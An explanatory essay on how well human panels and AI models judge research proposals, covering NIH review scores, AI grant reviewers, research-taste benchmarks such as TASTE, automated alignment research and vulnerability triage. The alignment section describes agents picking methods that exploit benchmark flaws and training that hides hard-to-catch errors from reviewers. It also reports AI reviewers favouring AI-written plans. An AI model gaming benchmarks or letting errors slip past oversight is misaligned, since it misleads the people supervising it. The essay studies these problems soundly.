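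The same reasoning can also be used to excuse a bad grant. Karnofsky accepted that funders who work this way risk being overconfident and underinformed, and recommended relying on people who know a field very well. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, pointed out that without good selection the approach amounts to giving at random. A random grant has the average value for its field, which may be lower than what a well-tested charity achieves. Wildeford offered money for a comparison of the two approaches at large foundations, but the project stopped in 2017 because most foundations had no public grant records. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder's current policy statement, adds that the funder's estimates are probably too high more often than too low, which can be a reason to choose the safer grant.

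Another objection is that a funder who expects to fail learns little from failing. If one grant in ten should succeed, there is still a 12% chance of 20 failures in a row. If one in 100 should succeed, it takes about 300 straight failures to cast serious doubt on the strategy. Sempere (2022) argues in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* that the funder could have realised sooner that its $200 million programme was unpromising. Coefficient Giving now has staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track the results. This should expose overconfidence about ordinary outcomes fairly quickly, but not about rare ones.

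### How well reviewers find the best proposals

The case for funding rare successes is much stronger if reviewers can recognise promising proposals. The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists give each application a percentile score. A score of 5 means about 5% of applications did as well or better.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) analysed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that grants that scored one standard deviation worse earned 15% fewer citations, led to 14% fewer patents and produced 19% fewer high-impact papers. These figures control for the applicant's publication record, field and institution. The drop was larger for the most successful papers, with 22% fewer in the top 0.1% by citations and 16% fewer in the top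 5%.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. The scores predicted whether a grant would earn more than the median number of citations with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. About 17% of the grants with a score of zero, the best possible, produced no citations.

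But explaining 1% of the variation can be valuable when outcomes have a heavy tail. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in percentile score came with 9.6 more citations on average. If the relationship is linear, a grant with a score of 1 would receive 182 more citations than one with a score of 20, which is more than the median grant's total of 128. If a funder could fund half of these proposals, choosing by score instead of by lottery would gain about 48 citations per grant, roughly 16% of the NIH average of 291. An AUC based on the median misses most of this gain because it counts a grant with 130 citations the same as one with 10,000.

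The straight line probably exaggerates the differences in the middle of the range. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than those with worse scores, but saw no such advantage from a score of 3 onward. Famous scientists may also get both better scores and more citations because they are famous. Li and Agha's adjustments for past record should remove some, but not all, of that effect.

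### Why scores are less informative near the funding line

Review scores can predict quality well across the full range of applications but poorly near the funding cutoff. Suppose scores and true quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and lower percentiles mean better scores. A proposal at the 10th percentile is better than one at the 90th about 85% of the time, but a proposal at the 9th is better than one at the 11th only 52% of the time, because their scores are so close.

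Looking only at funded proposals also lowers the correlation. If r is the correlation among all applications, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by that of all scores, the correlation within the group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

The top 20% of a normal distribution has a standard deviation about 0.47 times that of the whole distribution, so a correlation of 0.5 overall falls to 0.26 within that group. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, report that a test for trainee pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with passing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

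This accounts for some of the weak result at the NIH. The correlation between scores and citations in the reanalysis was about 0.09, which by the formula corresponds to about 0.19 across all applications. The true figure could be higher because of how NIH institutes chose which grants to fund. Lindner and Nakamura found that the institutes funded about 15% of grants out of order, picking the most promising applications with poor scores and often negotiating changes before funding them. This makes poorly scored applications look better than they were as a group. They also doubt that citations measure scientific impact, and conclude that a proper test would require funding projects at random across the entire range of scores.

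### Novelty and tolerance of failure

Random error near the funding line does less damage than error that falls mainly on unusual ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Random assignment rules out the explanation that novel proposals went to harsher reviewers. The scores alone don't establish that reviewers were wrong, since very novel projects may fail more often.

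Even a modest penalty matters when funding is scarce. Marking a typical proposal down by half a standard deviation cuts its chance of funding from 50% to 31% if the funder accepts half of all proposals, and from 10% to 4% if it accepts a tenth. These errors matter a great deal when the novel proposals include most of the potential breakthroughs, yet they would barely affect overall agreement between reviewers.

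Funders can also affect how much risk scientists take after they receive a grant. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which gives scientists long-term support and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter NIH grants. The HHMI investigators produced both more highly cited papers and more flops. Greater risk-taking would explain this, but HHMI had chosen them, so they may already have differed from the comparison group. According to the blog Nintil, being female predicted selection by HHMI about four times as strongly as publishing a lot did. Selection evidently depended on more than publication records, so matching scientists on those records may leave important differences.

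### AI reviewers

Funders that try AI review usually check whether it agrees with human reviewers. La Caixa's reviewers look over the applications that its AI marks for rejection, and UKRI's planned trial will compare AI verdicts with past decisions. Neither comparison directly measures a proposal's value. If a panel's scores have a correlation of a with value, and the AI's scores have a correlation of b with the panel's, then the AI's correlation with value can lie anywhere within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of a × b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, that range runs from −0.33 to 0.81, so an AI that closely matches a weak panel could predict value much better than the panel does, or could tend to score worse proposals higher.

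The proposals that AI rejects are the hardest to learn about. CRANE's promised second review of its rejected proposals can reveal disagreement, but not what the projects would have achieved. A retrospective trial like UKRI's could reveal more, because panels funded some of the applications that the AI would have rejected, and evaluators could look up how those projects turned out. They would have to make sure that the AI hadn't learned the results in training, and they still wouldn't know how the applications rejected by both the panel and the AI would have turned out.

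Other funders restrict AI in review. The NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, the US National Science Foundation bars them from uploading proposals to unapproved tools, and the European Research Council does not let them delegate their judgement to AI. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, provides some support for this caution.

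In one study, one human researcher and three AI models each wrote a one-page plan for each of eight research ideas from physicists. Four human reviewers and two newer models then scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| Reviewer | Average for human-written plans | Average for AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
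| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

If scores are roughly normal, a cutoff that let through half of the AI-written plans would let through only 3 to 7% of the human-written ones. Both AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans for all eight ideas, while the human reviewers preferred the human-written plan for five. The AI reviewers also had trouble distinguishing among the best plans. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave full marks for clarity to all 16 plans written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

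The AI-written plans may really have been better organised, and nobody knows which plans would have led to the best science. The sample is small, and the human reviewers often disagreed. But all the plans for a given idea started from the same title, background and goal, so the AI reviewers were rewarding differences in planning and presentation, which matter much less than the idea to a funder looking for breakthroughs.

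An AI reviewer's verdict can also depend on which proposals it has just read. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three small commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a different random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The other two models showed the same tendency.

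Some batches were also reviewed more harshly as a whole. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of success in a typical batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation harsher. A funder that screens its applications in a single pass is therefore selecting partly at random without knowing it.

Averaging over many shuffled batches largely solves this problem for ranking. With 25 batches, the acceptance rate of a borderline proposal has a standard error of 10 percentage points. But averaging can mislead a funder comparing groups, such as a high-risk programme and a conventional one. Li and Ding simulated two groups with the same average quality, one of which varied much more. The average of the accept-or-reject verdicts wrongly favored the more varied group in 83% of simulations with 30 batches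 and 98% with 150, so adding batches made the error more common.

This happens because a yes-or-no verdict gives no extra credit for quality beyond what is needed for a yes. When the judge rejects most proposals, the varied group gains more acceptances from its best members than it loses from its worst, but the bias favors the less varied group when the judge accepts most proposals. Li and Ding correct for this bias by fitting a statistical model of the order and batch effects, which recovers the judge's underlying opinion, though that opinion may still be wrong.

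### When many funders use the same model

A scientist whose proposal fails at one funder can usually try another. This protects great proposals from one funder's mistake only to the extent that other funders make different mistakes. Suppose that human panels each miss a great proposal half the time, independently of one another, and that an AI model misses 20% of great proposals but misses the same ones every time. The table shows the chance that at least one funder will back a given great proposal.

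| Funders approached | Independent human panels | The same AI model at every funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% |

The AI is more accurate than each funder's own panel, but if every funder adopts it, a fifth of great proposals will never get funded. Under the panels, that share is 3% for scientists who apply five times. Individual funders could not discover this by testing the AI on their own applications.

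Real panels are not independent, since they share reviewers and tastes, and funders can give the same model different instructions. Batch effects also help a little, because a borderline proposal may land in a more lenient batch next time, but they don't help a proposal that the model always underrates. Using models from different companies may not help much. Liu and colleagues found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI both preferred AI-written plans, and both companies' models gave their highest average scores to plans written by ChatGPT. This is evidence of shared preferences, but the experiment was small and didn't measure how often real funders reject the same proposals.

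### Champions, lotteries and funding rejected proposals

Funders can protect unusual proposals by letting a single enthusiastic reviewer, a champion, get a proposal funded despite the other reviewers' doubts. Karnofsky argued that a compromise among many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to have an extraordinarily high upside, and wanted the best-informed person in each field to make most of the decisions.

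Whether champions help depends on how many bad proposals they support. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each recognises a great proposal 30% of the time and wrongly supports an ordinary one 5% of the time. The table applies three rules to the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, ten of them great, with money for 100 grants. If more than 100 proposals qualify, the funder chooses among them at random, and if fewer do, it fills the remaining places at random.

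| Supporters needed, out of five | Great proposals that qualify | Ordinary proposals that qualify | Great proposals funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 224 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 22 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.4 |

Requiring a majority does worst, but requiring only one supporter isn't enough either, because reviewers together back more ordinary proposals than the funder can afford. The funder could limit this by giving each reviewer a fixed number of picks. Five copies of the same AI model would not work as five reviewers, since they would tend to overlook the same proposals.

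Li and Agha found that the few grants with scores worse than 50 that NIH staff funded anyway did better than expected from their scores, which is weak evidence that champions can work. But these were only about 1% of funded grants, and staff may have improved the projects as well as choosing good ones. Sempere's criticism shows the risk of relying on a champion, since criminal justice reform was one of the two fields Karnofsky named as examples of where a single well-informed person should set the strategy.

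In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws at random among the rest. Fang and Casadevall argue for one in *Research Funding* and, based on their reanalysis of the NIH data, suggest drawing among the top 20%. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants by then. By the rough estimate above, drawing among the top 20% could lose about 16% of citations if the funder can pay for half of those applications. The funder would have to weigh that loss against the time reviewers save. Funding the top 2% outright and drawing lots for the rest should lose fewer citations, since the scores seem most informative at the very top.

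Lotteries also make funders' mistakes less correlated, because a proposal that loses one draw has another chance in the next. But they can't help a proposal that an AI screen has removed. To find out how many great proposals the screen removes, a funder would have to fund a random sample of rejected proposals.

Funding random rejected proposals sacrifices a lot of value when the AI is good. In the funding example, the proposals Assistant B flags are worth 91 units each on average, and those it rejects are worth about 2. Moving five of the 100 grants to random rejected proposals would reduce the total value by about 5%, with less than a 1% chance of including the one great proposal that B missed. If the AI were no better than chance, 1% of its rejected proposals would be great, and a funder would need to make about 300 such grants without a great success to rule out that possibility with 95%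 confidence.

Few funders could afford 300 such grants, but those that use the same model could pool their results. Sixty funders making five grants each would reach that number. They would have to wait years for the outcomes, and by then they would probably have switched to a newer model. If they kept the original proposals, they could test the new model on them, provided its training data didn't reveal how the projects turned out.

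## AI judgement of AI safety research directions

AI companies face the same problem as funders when they decide which safety research to pursue. This research tries to understand and reduce the risks from AI systems. AI is already speeding up the work that makes models more capable, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) argues that companies may have to automate safety research too for it to keep up. An automated researcher has to decide what to work on, and a poor choice can waste months.

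Often there is no quick way to tell whether a choice of safety research direction was good. A method for controlling a future model can't be tested on that model until someone builds it. Even then, if nothing goes wrong, the method may have worked or the danger may never have been real. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which requires researchers to work out what a model believes and intends.

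Designing experiments for a fixed problem is much easier to grade. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight AI research tasks and had a separate model write the code, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Leading models have doubled this efficiency about every three months since December 2025, but their performance measured by final scores on the same tasks has doubled only every 14.6 months.

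Skill at designing experiments may not carry over to choosing problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### How TASTE was built

TASTE tests whether a model can tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Its makers built it in four steps.

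1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic, and worked out questions that might have prompted them. It then wrote 80 new proposals per question. Several rounds of AI grading, with some human guidance, cut these to three per question, or 135 proposals for 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored each proposal.
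3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs.

The filters were necessary because the researchers usually disagreed. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion. Choosing at random would match 50% of the time.

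| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement was higher only for confident judgements made after discussion, at 68%, but that figure comes from 65 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be chance. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement further, to 83% for proposals on the same question and 79% for proposals on different ones, but fewer than 2% of the roughly 8,800 comparisons available after discussion passed both filters.

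Baig and colleagues estimate that people agree with the labels 77% of the time for the final 92 pairs. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they compared scores from different people. This probably lowers the estimate, because some people mark more harshly than others. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both proposals. However, they tested the filters on the same scores they used to estimate agreement, which may raise the estimate. When they chose at random which pairs to drop to meet the limit of ten, the estimates ranged from 70% to 82%.

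### Scores close to chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the test had only 92 pairs.

Nineteen models that guessed would produce very similar results. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and we would expect the best to reach about 60%. The real scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points and an average of 52%. So Fable 5's overall score is weak evidence of any skill, even though it is near the edge of what chance would produce for a single model.

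Other results for Fable 5 are more encouraging. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A model that guessed would score that high less than once in 1,000 tries, though this figure overstates the evidence because there were 19 models and the pairs share proposals. Fable 5's overall score also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

Together, the 69% and the 60% imply that it correctly judged only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, although they were told not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

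Newer models haven't done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reports that two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A low score can be bad luck, since a model that guessed at random would get 45% or less about one time in six. It could also mean that the model consistently favored proposals these researchers disliked.

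The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may have made the task unusually hard for AI. Claude had already discarded most of the proposals it judged weak, so the remaining differences in quality were probably ones it had trouble detecting. Grant scores are less informative among funded applications for the same reason. Models might do much better on an unfiltered pool, where some proposals are obviously bad.

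Readers also objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four minutes discussing it. The models couldn't search the web, and most wrote no more than a few thousand tokens per answer. Another reader pointed out that the researchers agreed no better than chance until they had discussed their judgements, which the models couldn't do. One of the benchmark's makers accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, but argued that a good reasoning model should make better use of extra thinking time than of a scripted debate. Of the five models whose results Baig and colleagues highlight, only Fable 5 improved with more thinking time both when comparing pairs and when scoring single proposals.

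### What agreement with experts leaves out

Even a high score on TASTE wouldn't show that a model can find the most valuable research, because every pair counts equally. Only two of the 50 proposals in the benchmark received the top mark from the researcher whose preference set the label, and each appears in at most ten pairs. A model that always rejected both and got every other pair right would score at least 78%, slightly more than the human estimate.

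Weighting each pair by its score gap would hardly help. Every gap is between two and four points, so no pair could count more than twice as much as another. If the best direction is worth a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, a five-point scale can't record that. The proposals probably didn't vary that much in value anyway, since one model wrote them all and the selection favored those resembling existing human proposals.

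The filters also remove most of the proposals that experts argue about. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both researchers found the text confusing. Different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave caused 23% of disagreements, and different views on importance, novelty and practicality caused 21%. Removing misreadings improves the test, but removing the other disagreements leaves out some of the decisions where good judgement would be most useful, including the unpopular bets that Karnofsky wanted funders to consider.

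Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so a model can improve its score by learning what those few people like. When the models were shown past judgements as examples, the score of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66%. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that models given examples often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher preferred.

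Baig and colleagues defend agreement as the only available standard. Without measurable outcomes, someone has to judge the research, and the labels mean little if experts can't agree on them. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 53% implies that q is 62%, so a perfect judge would match one researcher's labels only 62% of the time. The filters raised agreement to 77%, which by this estimate raised q, the highest score that real skill could earn, to 87%.

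The calculation fails if experts make the same mistakes. They could agree on 77% of pairs while picking the better proposal in only 60%. A perfect judge would then score 60%, as Fable 5 did. Fable 5's sensitivity to the order of proposals makes it very unlikely to be a perfect judge, but the TASTE score alone can't rule that out. A model that matched experts could still save them time by giving feedback they would otherwise write. An evaluator needs something other than agreement with experts to find out whether the model could correct them.

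### Citations, publications and reviewers' scores

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) instead ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly they gained citations. Models compared short descriptions of two papers' approaches at a time and picked the better one, and the researchers combined these choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at predicting the citation order. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation order.

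The test included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it couldn't show whether a model recognises unproductive ideas. Citation speed also favours work that many people can use immediately. A safety method for a problem that doesn't exist yet would probably score badly, however important it might become.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tests models on writing proposals instead of judging them. The models see the literature up to 2025 and are scored on how closely their proposals match what researchers in the same field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models matched the broad directions of their fields but fell far short on concrete approaches. This usefully tests whether a model understands where a field is going. But a model would get little or no credit for an excellent idea that everyone else had missed, because no published work would resemble it.

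*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower standard, reviewers' scores for soundness. The researchers started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and extracted the research plans, without the results, from 1,099 of them. They labelled a plan sound if the paper's average soundness score was high, and unsound if it was low. They left out papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers.

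Twelve models judged the plans, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong.

| Prompt | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes, from 59% with the standard prompt to 58% with the strict one, even though the kind of mistake changes completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from having the best balance of the 12 models to rejecting every plan.

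Which prompt is better depends on how much value each kind of mistake loses. For every 100 sound and 100 unsound plans, the strict prompt rejects 56 more sound plans and 54 more unsound ones. It is therefore worth using only if an unsound project wastes at least about as much as an average sound project gains. If only one plan in ten is sound, the strict prompt is still worse whenever an average sound project gains more than nine times what an unsound one wastes. That is likely when a few sound projects are very valuable, unless the strict prompt happens to accept those projects.

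The comparison is somewhat unfair because the conference reviewers had seen the results of the research and the models hadn't. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still accepted 64.8% of the plans these researchers called unsound. The standard also doesn't measure importance, so a careful study of a trivial question counts as sound.

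In Chen and colleagues' study of student proposals, GPT-4.1 ordered 80.5% of pairs the same way as the panel, close to the individual reviewers' 83.1%, but it picked the panel's favourite less often than they did. The AI judges came closest to human agreement on detail and clarity. They were generally further from it on novelty and feasibility, which matter more when choosing a direction.

GPT-4.1 also scored proposals written with AI help 0.18 points higher than the others, while the human panel scored them only 0.04 higher. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Every proposal in TASTE is AI-written, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether a model would favor AI proposals over human ones.

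### What happened when researchers ran the experiments

Experimental results can be used to test AI judgement without relying on what experts think of a proposal. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers and tested whether language models could predict which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that was fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs and could search for related papers was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. On language-processing ideas, the fine-tuned system scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

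This is much stronger evidence of skill than anything on TASTE, and it also shows that experts can be poor judges of which idea will work. The system was less accurate on unpublished ideas, at 63.6%, but still better than guessing. However, the test gives a narrow win by one method over another the same weight as a wide one. It also uses benchmarks that are already chosen, so it can't measure whether a model would choose a problem worth solving.

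In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 experts to carry out research ideas, randomly assigning each expert an idea from either a person or a language model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

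Expert scores given before a project starts can therefore be systematically biased. A judge trained to agree with the first set of reviewers would have learned to overrate AI ideas. TASTE's labels are also scores given before execution, although a bias toward AI ideas can't affect comparisons between two AI-written proposals.

The results after execution still depended on reviewers' opinions, but the reviewers had much more evidence. The main drawback is the time required. The 43 projects took over 4,300 hours, and if one direction in 100 were exceptionally valuable, a random set of 43 would have about a 65% chance of containing none. The study can compare typical AI and human ideas, but it can't show which source produces more of the rare exceptional ones.

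### Two views of automated alignment research

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how well AI can do alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that automated research is dangerous when it is hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgement lets errors through. They expect undetected errors to concentrate where reviewers are weakest.

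Suppose an AI starts out producing 1,000 research results, 100 of which are wrong. Fifty have a kind of error that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the other 50 have a kind they catch 10% of the time. The developers train the AI on the reviewers' corrections, and each round of training removes errors of each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

| | Errors that are easy to catch | Errors that are hard to catch | True error rate | Error rate that reviewers see |
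|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| After one round | 5 | 45 | 5% | 0.9% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.1% | 0.45% |

The reviewers see errors fall by 91%, but the true fall is 59%, and almost all the remaining errors are of the kind they usually miss. This happens without the AI trying to deceive anyone. The harm depends on what those errors are about. If they include mistakes about whether a powerful model can be trusted, errors would remain where the stakes are high, and a low average error rate would be falsely reassuring.

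For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent worked on one failure at a time, searching the literature, proposing a method, training the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and measuring the result before trying again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

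Both papers can be right because the agents could quickly find out whether an idea had worked. The Anthropic paper makes this point, citing Bowkis and colleagues, and explains that a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. An agent that can test ideas this way doesn't need to judge in advance which ones are good. If one idea in 50 works, an agent that picks ideas at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works in 100 tries. At half an hour each, those tries take about 50 hours on one chip.

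Research directions like those in TASTE are far more expensive to try. The fellowship that the proposals imitate gives two people four months and a computing budget of $15,000 a month. Running 100 such projects would take about 67 person-years and at least $6 million of computing, and many would still end without a measurement that settles whether the direction was worthwhile. Choosing between directions therefore depends on judgement, which TASTE tried to measure.

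Other evidence fits this explanation. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, but it greatly reduced Regret@3 on machine-learning experiments when it could read the results of earlier ones. The system built by Wen and colleagues also needed thousands of measured outcomes before it could predict new ones. AI judges may do well wherever they have enough feedback to learn from. The comparison with TASTE is uncertain, though, because its labels are noisy and it has few pairs, so a model with moderate skill could still score close to 50%.

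Quick measurement doesn't remove the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues. An agent that tries many methods and keeps the best-scoring one will sometimes pick a method that exploits a flaw in the benchmark, just as very large docking screens pick out artefacts. People also have to decide which failures to measure. If AI makes rapid progress on those, a company may put more effort into them simply because the results are visible. A dangerous failure with no benchmark could then get less attention, and neither the agents' success rate nor a score on TASTE would reveal the mistake.

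## Triage of software vulnerabilities

People often learn within months which software flaws mattered, because they can watch which ones attackers use, whereas it can take years to learn whether a warning about AI safety mattered. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker steal data, take over a system or shut it down. Most organisations have more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they have to choose which to fix first, which security teams call triage. Jacobs and Roytman reported in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* in 2019 that about half of firms were falling behind on fixing them.

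AI is adding to the backlog. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that its Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and the projects' maintainers had fixed 629.

### How few flaws attackers use

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue lists publicly known software flaws. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, produced with FIRST, an international association of security response teams, covers 237,687 of them. Researchers had seen attackers exploit only about 6%. Attacks on fewer than 5% of those exploited flaws reached more than one organisation in ten, and attacks on half of them never reached more than one in 5,000. At most 0.3% of published flaws therefore became a widespread problem.

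A tool that labelled every flaw "never exploited" would be right about 94% of the time and would prevent no attacks. The true share of flaws that are exploited is probably higher than 6%, since that figure includes only attacks that someone detected. Careful attacks on a few valuable targets are the easiest to miss, and they can be among the most damaging.

### Severity, probability and coverage

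Security teams mainly use three guides to decide what to fix.

- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data they could read, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days.
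- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used.

CVSS measures how bad an attack would be, and EPSS measures how likely one is. Cisco Talos suggests that a flaw with a high CVSS score and a very low EPSS score can probably be fixed after a medium-severity flaw with an EPSS score of 0.7.

Security researchers compare such rules by recall and precision, which they call coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects for fixing, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects. The table shows these measures for 6,550 flaws from Jacobs and Roytman's presentation, 276 of which attackers exploited. The accuracy column is calculated from the presentation's counts.

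| Rule | Flaws selected | Accuracy | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix nothing | 0 | 95.8% | 0% | – |
| CVSS 10 | 432 | 90.4% | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| CVSS 9 or more | 813 | 85.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |
| CVSS 7 or more | 2,773 | 58.7% | 62.7% | 6.2% |
| First version of EPSS, same coverage | 1,091 | 84.4% | 62.7% | 15.9% |

EPSS is clearly better than CVSS here because it finds as many exploited flaws with less than half the work, but it scores lower on accuracy than a policy of fixing nothing.

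Version 3 of EPSS, which began publishing scores in 2023, was much better. According to the Cyentia Institute, a team that fixed every flaw with a score of at least 0.1 would have had 80% coverage and 50% efficiency. For every 1,000 exploited flaws, this rule catches 800, misses 200 and selects 800 that nobody exploits, so it makes 1,000 mistakes in total. A tool that always predicts "not exploited" misses all 1,000 exploited flaws, so it also makes 1,000 mistakes. The two have the same accuracy, however many flaws there are overall.

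Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS v4, from March 2025, with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. To cover about 75% of the flaws exploited in the next 30 days, a team would need to fix 6% of all flaws using EPSS, or 51% using the CVSS rule. Efficiency, the share of flaws selected for fixing that were exploited, was 47% with EPSS and 6% with CVSS.

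Empirical Security released EPSS version 5, the current version, in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. The score is probably the area under the precision-recall curve, because a random ranking would then score the share of flaws that attackers exploit. It averages over every cutoff, so a team that can fix only 2% of its flaws can't use the score to tell how many exploited ones it would catch. The announcement doesn't give coverage or efficiency at any cutoff.

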